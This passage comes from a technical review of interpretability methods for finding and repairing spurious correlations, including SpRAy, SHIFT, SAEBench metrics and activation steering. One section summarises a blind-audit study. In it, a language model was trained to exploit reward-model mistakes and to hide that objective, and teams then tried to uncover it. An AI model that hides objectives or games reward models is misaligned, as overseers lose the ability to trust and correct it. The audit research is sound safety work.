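Even these labels took a lot of manual work, because automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups. The researchers instead plotted the embeddings in several ways and drew the clusters by hand. They also found the best layer by trial and error. For Squares this was an intermediate layer, and for the other datasets it was usually one of the last two. They knew which confounder they were looking for, so they could tell when they had found it. They doubt that someone without this knowledge would have got the same results, so the table probably overstates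 how well SpRAy discovers unknown confounders.

In another respect, the scoring may be too harsh. Some Camelyon17 images from one hospital have a black bar across them, and by chance all of these images showed healthy tissue. SpRAy grouped images by the bar instead of the colour cast. On Blond, it often grouped photographs by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender count these as failures because the clusters didn't match the confounder they had chosen. But the bar was correlated with the label in the training data, so the network may have relied on it. If it did, SpRAy had found a fault that nobody had named, which is what a developer would want from it. Pasting the bar onto other images and checking whether the predictions changed would have been a good test. The researchers left these cues to future work because they had no labels for them.

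### What poor labels do to a repair

Delzer and Bender repeated their corrections using SpRAy's labels on the five variants for which it produced usable labels. The table gives average group accuracy (AGA) on test images, in percent, with the change from the result using true labels in brackets.

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 (0.0) | 64.2 (+2.9) | 76.1 (−2.5) | 86.8 (+7.2) |
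| Squares, asymmetric | 68.8 (−5.1) | 76.8 (−0.3) | 76.2 (−9.0) | 90.4 (−2.0) |
| Smiling, symmetric | 54.0 (−3.5) | 59.6 (+3.3) | 64.6 (−1.3) | 57.0 (−11.7) |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 77.5 (−4.3) | 77.0 (−4.0) | 76.5 (−5.0) | 75.8 (+0.7) |
| Follicles | 76.1 (−6.6) | 73.5 (−5.7) | 78.3 (+1.7) | 68.8 (−11.0) |

Some of these changes are noise. SpRAy mislabelled only about 3 of the 1,000 images in symmetric Squares, yet RR-ClArC gained 7 points there. P-ClArC lost 9 points on asymmetric Squares, where the labels were almost as good.

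RR-ClArC lost the most. On symmetric Smiling it fell from 68.7% to 57.0%, losing about two thirds of its improvement over the uncorrected classifier. On Follicles it ended up below the uncorrected classifier's 72.5%.

Mislabelled validation images, rather than a bad concept vector, seem to explain the result for Smiling. Of the 20 versions of the corrected network that scored best in validation, one did about as well on test images as the best version trained with true labels, so the repair had worked despite the noisy labels. The researchers didn't select that version because SpRAy had also mislabelled the validation images, and another version scored higher on them. A SpRAy user could fix this by checking the labels of a few dozen validation images by hand, provided they had already worked out what the confounder was.

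Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) needs no group labels, so SpRAy's errors don't affect it. Its counterfactuals also give people a way to discover a fault, since someone who saw the watermark grow bolder while the face stayed the same would have a strong hint about what is wrong. But the teacher in these experiments was a network, so CFKD could repair a classifier without anyone finding out what the fault was.

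### Whether people notice a fault they were not told about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of discovery in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted one of three confounders in a single class of each training set: a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. The tasks were to judge hand and knee radiographs and to recognise dog breeds.

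To check that a network relied on the confounder, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often the answer switched to the confounded class. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every confounder and class. They then compared explanations of faulty and normal networks, using four kinds of heatmap, TCAV, and *influence functions*, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction.

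TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but it had trouble with the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only legitimate concepts, such as clinical signs in a radiograph, the scores for faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly. A non-significant difference is weak evidence that the scores were the same, but the result makes sense because a CAV tests only the concept it was built for.

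Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some participants that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
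|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the confounder is unknown. That slightly overstates the result, because people who had heatmaps or TCAV but no warning still rated the faulty model one point lower than the normal one. The explanations apparently made them less confident in the model, but not enough to reject it.

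The study did not test methods that discover concepts, such as ACE or sparse autoencoders, which might do better when the confounder is unknown.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a way to score any type of explanation on this task and, like Adebayo and colleagues, compares explanations of models with and without the fault. A developer has only one model and doesn't know whether it has the fault, so a difference found this way may still be hard to use in practice.

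### Heatmaps that highlight whatever stands out

Adebayo and colleagues also found that heatmaps often highlighted the planted confounder in normal networks, which did not rely on it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, studied this problem directly. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs:

- In the *confounded* version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark.
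- In the *balanced* version, half of each class had it, so it said nothing about the label.
- In the third version, no photograph had it.

The confounded networks did rely on the watermark. On test images with the same confounding, they gave a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat 92% of the time. This fell to 79% when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

Clark and colleagues then produced heatmaps with five methods, including two variants of LRP, and measured the relative importance of the watermarked region $W$:

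$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{mean importance of the pixels in } W}{\text{mean importance of all pixels in the image}}$$

If a heatmap reflects what the network has learned, this ratio should be clearly higher for confounded networks than for the others. Instead, it was around 2 for images with a watermark and around 1 for images without one, whichever version the network had been trained on. The heatmaps even assigned the watermark the most importance for networks trained without any watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while the type of training, confounded or balanced, explained only 2% to 3%.

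The heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. They also depended on how the images were stored. When the researchers inverted the pixel values, so that dark pixels had high values, networks trained on the inverted images were about as accurate as those trained on the originals. But with two of the methods, including one variant of LRP, adding a watermark now made its region look less important.

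These results weaken the best-known evidence for using heatmaps to find confounders. A heatmap could highlight a watermark even if the classifier didn't rely on it, so a heatmap alone would not have shown that the horse classifier relied on the watermark. The stronger evidence came from pasting the watermark onto a picture of a Ferrari, which changed the classifier's answer.

The finding has limits. Clark and colleagues tested one type of network, used each method's default settings, and did not test concept vectors or sparse autoencoders. They also ignored the sign of each pixel's importance. In a confounded network, the watermark should count towards "dog" and against "cat", and a signed heatmap might show this.

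SpRAy does build on heatmaps, though, and the finding affects its two uses differently. If heatmaps highlight a watermark wherever there is one, clustering them may still be a good way to label which images have a watermark. But a watermark cluster is poor evidence that the network relies on the watermark. The same applies to the black bar on Camelyon17, because it also stands out.

### Blind audits of a language model

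In a blind audit, investigators have to identify a fault that was planted in a model. Unlike the participants who rated dog-breed classifiers, they can choose their own tools and follow up on anything suspicious. Anthropic's summary *Auditing Hidden Objectives* presents such audits as a way to look for hidden objectives instead of judging a model only by how it appears to behave.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted in a language model the objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even where this made its answers worse. A *reward model* is a second model that scores the language model's answers according to what people are expected to prefer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit them.

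*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* first trained the model on invented documents about 52 such mistakes, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and kept back the other 5. The model went on to exploit those 5 as well, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just 47 separate habits. Training also penalised the model for admitting to the objective, so asking about it was unlikely to reveal it.

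Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams found the objective, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders (SAEs), searches of the training data, and "behavioural attacks", which are prompts designed to bring out behaviour that a model normally hides. The fourth team could only converse with the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

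This is better evidence of discovery than any of the image experiments, because the investigators didn't know the answer. The result suggests that ordinary questioning was not enough for one team, but it doesn't show how much the concept tools added. The team that failed had no access to the weights, which SAEs require. However, the successful teams also had the training data, and that may have been enough. With only four teams, the fourth could also have failed for unrelated reasons.

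The training data was probably more helpful here than it would be for a natural fault. It contained documents that described the reward models' mistakes in plain language, so a team that found them would have a good idea what to look for. The horse photographs came with no document explaining that the classifier would learn to rely on the watermark. To measure what SAEs add, researchers would need to plant a fault that the training data doesn't describe, give several teams the same model and data, and let only some use SAEs.

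## Testing sparse autoencoders on text classifiers

Sparse autoencoders can help someone find and repair a fault in a classifier without knowing beforehand what the fault is. The person inspects the latents that the classifier relies on, decides which are irrelevant to the task, and removes those. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced this procedure as SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). Marks, Rager and other colleagues have since turned it into automatic tests for comparing autoencoders.

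### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. Because the training data had no female professors or male nurses, Deep Feature Reweighting and Group DRO would have nothing to rebalance, unlike in the image experiments, where each rare group had at least a few examples. The test set contains equal numbers of all four combinations of profession and gender.

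The classifier is a logistic regression on the activations of the small language model Pythia-70M, averaged over the whole biography. SHIFT corrects the classifier in four steps.

1. **Find the latents that matter.** The researchers had trained autoencoders at many points in the language model. For each latent, they estimated how much the classifier's loss $m$ would change if the latent's value $z_j$ were zero:
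$$m(0) - m(z_j) \approx -z_j\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j}$$
If the value is 2 and the slope is −0.3, ablating the latent should raise the loss by about 0.6, so the classifier relies on it. For better accuracy, they averaged the slope over ten points between the latent's value and zero. This step left 67 latents.
2. **Read them.** For each latent, a person looked at the passages that activated it most and the words whose probability changed most when it was ablated. One latent responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely. Another responded to words like "RN" and "nurse". The researchers judged 55 of the 67 latents, including the first of these two, to be irrelevant to profession.
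3. **Ablate the irrelevant latents.**
4. **Retrain, if desired.** The logistic regression trains again on the same biased biographies, with the 55 latents still ablated.

The table gives results on the balanced test set, in percent. Gender accuracy is how often the answer matches the person's gender if "professor" counts as "man" and "nurse" as "woman". A classifier that ignores gender should get about 50%.

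| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Latent skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Oracle (trained on balanced data) | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

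Because the four groups are the same size, we can use the first two columns to calculate each classifier's accuracy on typical and untypical biographies. Average accuracy on the typical ones (male professors and female nurses) is profession accuracy plus gender accuracy minus 50. On the untypical ones (male nurses and female professors), it is profession accuracy minus gender accuracy plus 50. The original classifier was therefore right on 99.3% of the typical biographies and 24.5% of the untypical ones. SHIFT changed these figures to 92.5% and 84.5%.

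SHIFT lowers accuracy on typical biographies from 99.3% to 92.5%. The oracle gets 92.4% on the same groups, so the drop probably comes only from removing the help that gender had been giving. SHIFT still trails the oracle on untypical biographies, where the oracle gets 93.6%, but retraining closes most of that gap.

A *skyline* is a reference point that uses information the method doesn't have. The latent skyline uses the balanced set's gender labels to pick the 55 latents that contribute most to gender accuracy. Its profession accuracy is the same as SHIFT's, so a person choosing latents by reading them did as well as someone with the labels. SHIFT's apparent lead in worst group accuracy is less trustworthy. By the calculation above, the skyline averages 84.2% on untypical biographies, so if one of those groups had its reported worst group accuracy of 62.9%, the other would need 105.5%.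 The worst group can't be among the typical biographies either, so at least one of the skyline's three figures must be wrong or come from different data.

Marks and colleagues also wanted to run SHIFT on individual neurons, but they could interpret almost none of them. When they asked machine learning researchers to rate interpretability from 0 to 100, the most influential latents in this task averaged 81.5 and the most influential neurons 36.0. They therefore reported only a neuron skyline, which picks 55 neurons using the gender labels and still does much worse than SHIFT. Limiting the skyline to 55 neurons favours latents, because removing gender may take more neurons than that. In another of their experiments, on matching verbs to subjects, fewer than 100 latents and error terms explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons.

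Concept bottleneck probing is the rival method that needs no autoencoder. It describes each biography by its similarity to 20 chosen words, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and classifies it from those 20 numbers alone. The analyst chooses which evidence to keep, rather than which to remove as in SHIFT. The method came within about five points of SHIFT's profession accuracy before retraining and took much less work.

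SHIFT needs no gender labels, and in principle it works on a confounder nobody has thought of. But this experiment doesn't test that, because the researchers who interpreted the latents had introduced the confounder themselves.

### Whether the biographies are too easy

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this task is too simple to validate the method. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads, and a token-level latent responds to particular tokens in any context. Many of the latents that Marks and colleagues found do seem to be token-level, since they detect gendered pronouns or names.

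Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, provide a more direct check. They repeated the experiment with autoencoders at different points in Pythia-70M:

| Where the researchers ablated latents | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59% |
| Embedding and layers 0–4 (16 autoencoders) | 88% |
| Embedding only | 86% |
| Layers 0–4 only | 84% |
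| Layer 4 only, with one autoencoder of a newer type | 90% |

The embedding gives each token the same vector wherever it appears. A latent at the embedding can respond to "she" or "Mary", but it can't represent that a biography is about a woman. Yet ablating only these latents produced nearly all of the improvement. Deleting pronouns and first names from the biographies before training might therefore work about as well, without access to the network's activations. Marks and colleagues did not include this baseline.

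The post criticizes the dataset and explicitly does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. A harder test would use a confounder that a short list of words can't identify. For example, if all the professors' biographies were boastful and all the nurses' were modest, searching for particular words would be much less effective, and latents that respond to tone might have an advantage.

### Automating the test

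Reading 67 latents by hand is feasible once, but not for hundreds of autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues therefore turned SHIFT into an automatic score called *Spurious Correlation Removal* (SCR). They start with a biased classifier like the one above and rank latents by an attribution score:

$$I_j = (d_j \cdot p)\,\big(\bar{z}_j^{\,+} - \bar{z}_j^{\,-}\big)$$

Here $d_j$ is the latent's direction in the dictionary, $p$ is the weight vector of a linear classifier, and the second bracket is the difference between the latent's average value on positive and negative examples. If a latent averages 1.2 on women's biographies and 0.2 on men's, and $d_j \cdot p$ is 0.5, its score is $0.5 \times (1.2 - 0.2) = 0.5$. A latent that has the same average on both scores zero, even if its direction strongly affects the classifier.

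In the version closest to SHIFT, a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judges the latents instead of a human. For each latent, it receives five passages that activate the latent and the five words that the latent promotes most, and it rates how closely the latent relates to each concept from 0 to 4. The procedure then ablates high-scoring latents that the judge rates as unrelated to profession. The judge often gave a 0 to latents that were in fact related. Ablating those latents removes valid evidence, so the researchers spared any latent rated 1 or higher.

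The judge agreed only moderately with human labels. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If chance agreement is 50%, these values correspond to agreement on 72% and 79% of latents. The researchers had adjusted the prompts using 60 labelled examples. If they measured kappa on the same examples, agreement on new latents may be lower.

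*SAEBench* uses a faster version without the judge. It trains a second linear classifier to predict gender and ablates the latents with the largest attribution scores for that classifier, whether or not anyone can interpret them. Unlike P-ClArC's projection, ablating a latent changes nothing when the latent is inactive. Ablating an accurate gender latent would therefore have no effect on a biography that contained no sign of gender. R-ClArC uses a separate detector for the same purpose. The ablation changes the original activation, not the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, so gender information that the autoencoder failed to capture remains.

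The final score compares the improvement with the largest one that could be expected:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{abl}}$ are the biased classifier's accuracy before and after ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If accuracy rises from 0.62 to 0.85 and the oracle reaches 0.95, the score is $0.23/0.33 \approx 0.70$. The formula gives 0.86 for SHIFT, 0.69 for concept bottleneck probing and 0.44 for the neuron skyline when applied to the table from Marks and colleagues.

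Karvonen and colleagues found that scores with and without the judge correlate at 0.81, and that the judge could interpret most of the latents chosen by the faster version. The faster version is therefore a reasonable substitute for ranking autoencoders, but it removes the only step that required anyone to understand an explanation. An autoencoder whose latents nobody could interpret would still get a high SCR score if a few of them contained all the gender information and little else.

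Dropping the judge also removes the practical reason for using SHIFT. The second classifier needs biographies in which gender and profession don't always go together to choose latents that predict gender and not profession. Someone who had those biographies and their profession labels could train the oracle instead. *SCR* is therefore best understood as a measurement of autoencoders. It compares them mainly with one another, which Orgad and colleagues criticize as "grading on a curve".

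*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) made a similar substitution when it reran SHIFT with other autoencoders. It ablated the latents that contributed most to gender accuracy on the balanced set, trying between 1 and 200 of them, instead of asking a person which to ablate. The classifier then relied less on gender than it did with concept bottleneck probing, but the comparison is uneven because only the ablation used the gender labels.

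Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) change the first step of SHIFT in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. They find the relevant latents by sparse linear regression, which predicts the output from the latents while penalising every non-zero weight. They report accuracy comparable to existing methods with much less computation on a task where a model has to generalise to a different kind of data. Their method also uses regression to link latents in different layers, but it never intervenes on activations, so a link could mean only that two latents occur together. If gender and profession always coincide in the data, someone still has to decide which latents are legitimate.

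### Testing whether one class can be damaged alone

SCR needs a dataset with two labels that can be made to coincide, which few datasets have. *Targeted Probe Perturbation* (TPP), also from Karvonen and colleagues, works with any texts sorted into several classes. For each class, such as accountant, dentist or attorney, the researchers train a linear classifier (a *probe*) to recognise it. They then ablate the latents with the highest attribution scores for one class and measure the accuracy of every probe. Ideally, ablating the dentist latents would make the dentist probe much less accurate and leave the others unchanged.

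Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after ablating the latents for class $i$. *SAEBench* prints the score as

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_{i,j} - A_j) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_{i,j} - A_j)$$

Successful ablation lowers accuracy, so this formula gives good autoencoders a negative score. Yet *SAEBench* treats higher scores as better, so the intended quantity must be the average drop for the targeted class minus the average drop for the other classes. Here is an invented example, with drops in percentage points:

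| Latents ablated | Accountant probe | Dentist probe | Attorney probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 30 | 2 | 6 |
| Dentist | 1 | 20 | 3 |
| Attorney | 8 | 4 | 10 |

The targeted drops on the diagonal average 20 points and the other six average 4, so the score is 16 points, or 0.16.

The 2024 preprint gives the same formula with maxima in place of means. Taken literally, each maximum picks the change closest to zero, because the changes are negative. The example would then score $10 - 1 = 9$ points. This version would count only the smallest side effect, which is the opposite of what the test is for. If the maxima were meant to apply to the drops, the score would be $30 - 8 = 22$. *SAEBench* refers readers to the preprint for a full account of the method, so the maxima may be a misprint. The version with means fits the description best, but anyone comparing scores from the two papers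 should check which formula the code used.

TPP has also produced some suspicious results. Without the language-model judge, an autoencoder with random, untrained weights did relatively well. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder having about 9,000 active latents for each activation, which has only 2,304 dimensions. A trained autoencoder typically has between 20 and 200 active latents.

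As a different check, *SAEBench* trained autoencoders on two versions of the language model Pythia-1B, one fully trained and one with its random starting weights. The random version had learned nothing about professions. Autoencoders for the trained network did much better on SCR, as they should, but those for the random network did better on TPP.

*SAEBench* cautions against reading this as a flaw in TPP, because probes on the random network start from a lower accuracy and the scores may not be comparable. But a lower starting accuracy gives a probe less room to drop before it reaches chance, so it doesn't obviously explain a higher score. Until someone explains the result, a high TPP score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found concepts the network learned.

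### What predicts a good score

Developers of autoencoders usually judge them by sparsity and fidelity. They measure sparsity by the average number of active latents per activation, known as $L_0$. One measure of fidelity is *loss recovered*, which is how well the language model still predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activation. If the model's loss is 2 normally, 10 with the activation set to zero and 2.4 with the reconstruction, the autoencoder recovers $(10 - 2.4)/(10 - 2) = 95\%$ of the loss.

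*SAEBench* compared these measures with task scores for more than 200 autoencoders of seven types, trained on Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. The autoencoders that were best at reconstruction were often not the best at the tasks. On Gemma-2-2B, "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow concepts at the same time, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading types at the same sparsity. But they scored highest on SCR, TPP and sparse probing in the usual range of sparsity. The basic type, with a standard ReLU encoder, did badly on both reconstruction and SCR, so fidelity still has some relevance.

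Dictionary size has a similar effect. *SAEBench* increased the dictionary from about 4,000 latents to 65,000. This improved reconstruction and a score for how well a language model could describe individual latents, but SCR got worse for most types of autoencoder. Someone who chose the autoencoder with the most readable latents could therefore get one that is less useful for removing a confounder.

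A likely reason is that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely. One latent for "female" might become separate latents for pronouns, first names and family words, so ablating a fixed number removes less of the concept. Another problem is *feature absorption*. If a latent for "actress" already implies "female", a sparse autoencoder can use one fewer active latent by leaving "female" off whenever "actress" is on. Ablating "female" would then fail to remove the concept from biographies of actresses. Matryoshka autoencoders, which keep broad concepts alongside narrow ones, were the main exception to the decline.

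The best sparsity depends on the task too. SCR scores tended to peak at a moderate $L_0$, while TPP scores were highest at an $L_0$ above 400, where latents are usually harder to interpret. The two tests are meant to measure closely related abilities, so their disagreement is a reason not to rely on either alone. *SAEBench* recommends an $L_0$ of 50 to 150 as a compromise and advises against combining its metrics into one number.

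The advantage of Matryoshka autoencoders on SCR also disappeared on Pythia-160M. *SAEBench* suggests that smaller models represent professions and similar concepts less robustly. If so, a low score could reflect a weakness in the language model rather than in the autoencoder.

### Detecting a concept

Latents can also be used to detect a concept, for example to pick out dentists' biographies. *SAEBench* tests this with sparse probing, which fits a logistic regression to only the 1, 2 or 5 latents whose average activations differ most between positive and negative examples. The 35 tasks include recognising professions, languages, product categories and the sentiment of reviews.

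A single latent did clearly better than a single neuron, which reached only 65% accuracy on Gemma-2-2B. Scores for different autoencoders were close together and noisy, so the test doesn't help much in choosing between them.

Someone who wants a good detector would normally train a linear probe on the whole activation rather than use a single neuron. Such a probe reached 94% accuracy on the trained Pythia-1B network and 84% on the untrained version. Random weights contain no knowledge of professions or sentiment, so the 84% must come from the words in the text, which a random network passes on in scrambled form. Most of the information needed to do well on these tasks is evidently available without learned concepts.

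A latent has no obvious advantage over a linear probe trained on all the neurons. In a basic autoencoder, the encoder computes each latent as a weighted sum of the neurons and sets negative results to zero. Given enough labelled examples, a probe can learn an equally good weighted sum, with weights tuned to the task. So the comparison with single neurons shows that the autoencoder learned useful directions without labels, but not that detecting the concept requires an autoencoder.

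Latents might help more when labels are scarce, since choosing one good latent takes fewer examples than learning thousands of weights. They could also help someone notice that a probe relies on the wrong cue. *SAEBench* trains each probe on 4,000 examples, so it doesn't test whether latents help when labels are scarce. It also acknowledges that baseline methods beat autoencoders on several of its tasks, but keeps those tasks to cover a wider range of abilities.

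### How the set-up changes the scores

SCR requires a biased classifier, and whether a classifier is biased depends on how it was trained. Karvonen and colleagues found that training on large batches of biographies made the classifier for Gemma-2-2B almost ignore gender, with a gender accuracy below 55%. With smaller batches, the classifier relied more evenly on gender and profession. A high learning rate made the strength and even the direction of the bias vary between runs. The researchers therefore chose settings and pairs of classes for which the classifier relied noticeably on both signals.

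The larger language model also reversed the task. The table gives accuracy before and after ablation, using the best result that any autoencoder achieved.

| Language model and professions | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor and nurse | 77% → 52% | 72% → 91% |
| Pythia-70M, architect and journalist | 86% → 53% | 63% → 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor and nurse | 64% → 83% | 86% → 65% |
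| Gemma-2-2B, architect and journalist | 69% → 94% | 80% → 55% |

With Pythia-70M, removing gender improved the recognition of professions. The classifiers on Gemma-2-2B already relied mostly on profession, so there was little bias to remove. This suggests that the problem SHIFT was designed to fix is less serious in larger models, at least for this dataset. To get an effect large enough to compare autoencoders, the researchers instead ablated the *profession* latents and measured how much better the classifier became at recognising gender. This is a legitimate test of whether an autoencoder separates the two concepts, but it doesn't produce a useful classifier.

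The reversal helps because the SCR formula makes scores very sensitive to noise when a classifier's fault is mild. If the classifier starts at 86% and the oracle reaches 95%, each percentage point gained adds 0.11 to the score, compared with only 0.03 if the classifier starts at 62%.

The number of ablated latents is another arbitrary choice. Karvonen and colleagues increased it until different autoencoders had significantly different scores, which took more latents for larger language models. This is a sensible way to design a test that distinguishes between autoencoders, but it means the test does so partly because the number was chosen to make their scores differ. *SAEBench* reports results for 20 latents because a person could still inspect that many by hand. The autoencoder types ranked similarly with 5 to 50 latents, but not with 500.

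Finally, people choose the concepts. The tests cover gender, a few professions, sentiment and some product categories, which involve only a small fraction of an autoencoder's latents. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that these concepts may not match how the language model represents things. A network might have no single representation of gender and use pronouns, names and family words independently. If an autoencoder described this accurately, more of its latents would have to be removed to remove gender, and it could score lower than an autoencoder that merged the three into a single latent.

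## Steering generated text and images through concepts

The SCR and TPP scores measure how removing latents affects a classifier. Steering tests a concept by changing what a generative model writes or draws. If a latent or a direction in activation space stands for "baseball", increasing it should make a language model write about baseball, whatever the user asked for. The text should also stay fluent and still answer the request. If a user asks for a soup recipe and the model just repeats the word "baseball", the output contains the concept but is neither fluent nor a recipe.

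Steering can also expose mistakes in a latent's label. The label describes the inputs that activate the latent, but raising the latent's activation tests its effect on the output, which may not match the label.

### Adding a direction and clamping a latent

The simplest way to steer is to add a multiple of the concept's direction to the activation at every token. With a sparse autoencoder, the alternative is *clamping*, which holds latent $j$ at a chosen value $\alpha$. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, clamp a latent by recording what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, changing the latent, and adding the missing part back. In the notation used earlier:

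$$e = a - \hat{a}, \qquad z'_i = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } i = j \\ z_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}, \qquad a' = W_{\text{dec}}\, z' + b_{\text{dec}} + e$$

Everything except latent $j$ cancels out, which leaves

$$a' = a + (\alpha - z_j)\, d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the latent's direction. If $a = (10, 10)$, $d_j = (0.6, 0.8)$, $z_j = 5$ and $\alpha = 25$, the new activation is $(10, 10) + 20 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (22, 26)$. With a reconstruction error of $(1, -2)$, leaving out $e$ would give $(21, 28)$ instead, so the text could change for reasons unrelated to the concept. When the latent is inactive, clamping it to $\alpha$ is the same as adding $\alpha d_j$.

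Every steering method has a strength like $\alpha$. If it is too low, steering has no effect, and if it is too high, the text usually becomes repetitive and incoherent. To compare methods fairly, we therefore have to measure how much of the concept each one can add before the text gets worse.

### Ten topics in four language models

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for ten simple topics, including "coffee", "yoga" and "San Francisco". They steered four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B, while the models continued open-ended prompts such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished". Their *intervention success rate* is the share of continuations that contain the topic word.

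A language model also rated each text's coherence, which covers grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. Plotting coherence against the success rate at different intervention strengths gives the *coherence-intervention tradeoff*. A good method reaches a high success rate before coherence drops.

The methods included sparse autoencoders, linear probes, and steering vectors, which are the difference between average activations with and without the topic. Bhalla and colleagues also adapted the *logit lens* and the *tuned lens*. The logit lens multiplies a middle layer's activation by the matrix that normally turns the last layer's activation into a score for every token. To steer towards coffee, they raised the score of the token "coffee" and converted the scores back into an activation. The tuned lens adds a learned transformation to this process.

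The lenses did best overall. The logit lens had a success rate of about 0.5 and the tuned lens about 0.6, with coherence close to that of the unedited model. Autoencoders, probes and steering vectors needed much larger changes to the activations and damaged the text more at the same success rate. One exception was ReFT-r1, which trains a direction specifically for steering. It beat the lenses on Gemma 2 2B, the only model it was available for.

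Asking the model to talk about the topic gave a better tradeoff than any of these methods. The success rate of prompting did not always reach 100%, but Bhalla and colleagues generated only 30 tokens per text, and they note that the rate approaches 100% in longer texts.

The design favoured the lenses in two ways. A lens raises the score of one word, and the test checks for that same word. Bhalla and colleagues found that a latent labelled "references to coffee" sometimes stood for beans as well, so raising it could produce a text about beans, which counted as a failure. They also did not add the reconstruction error back, so the autoencoder changed the activation even before they adjusted a latent, a problem that probes and steering vectors did not have.

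Lenses don't help much with concepts that don't correspond to a few words. For gendered language, the researchers could select tokens such as "she" and "her", but no set of tokens would make the model write in French. Prompting did particularly well there. Autoencoders often produced repetition or nonsense on the harder concepts. One text steered towards religion included the question "did you know that the piano is actually a Christian Muslim?"

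The changes autoencoders made to activations were almost perpendicular to those the lenses made, even when both methods produced the topic word. More than one direction can therefore make a model write about yoga, so we can't tell from a successful intervention which direction the model normally uses.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison, with two tasks, on the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It tests two layers of each model, with 500 concepts per layer sampled from the published labels of sparse autoencoders.

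In *concept detection*, a method has to tell texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. Some texts without the concept are deliberately difficult because they use a related word in another sense. Methods are compared by AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

In *model steering*, a method has to add the concept to the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model judges each answer on three ratings of 0, 1 or 2: how well the answer includes the concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

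$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$. A single zero makes the overall score zero, so gibberish scores zero even if it mentions baseball often.

The table gives average scores over both layers of each model, and over all four layers for detection.

| Method | Detection | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
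| LoReFT (fine-tuning through activations) | – | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small added matrices) | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference vector | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
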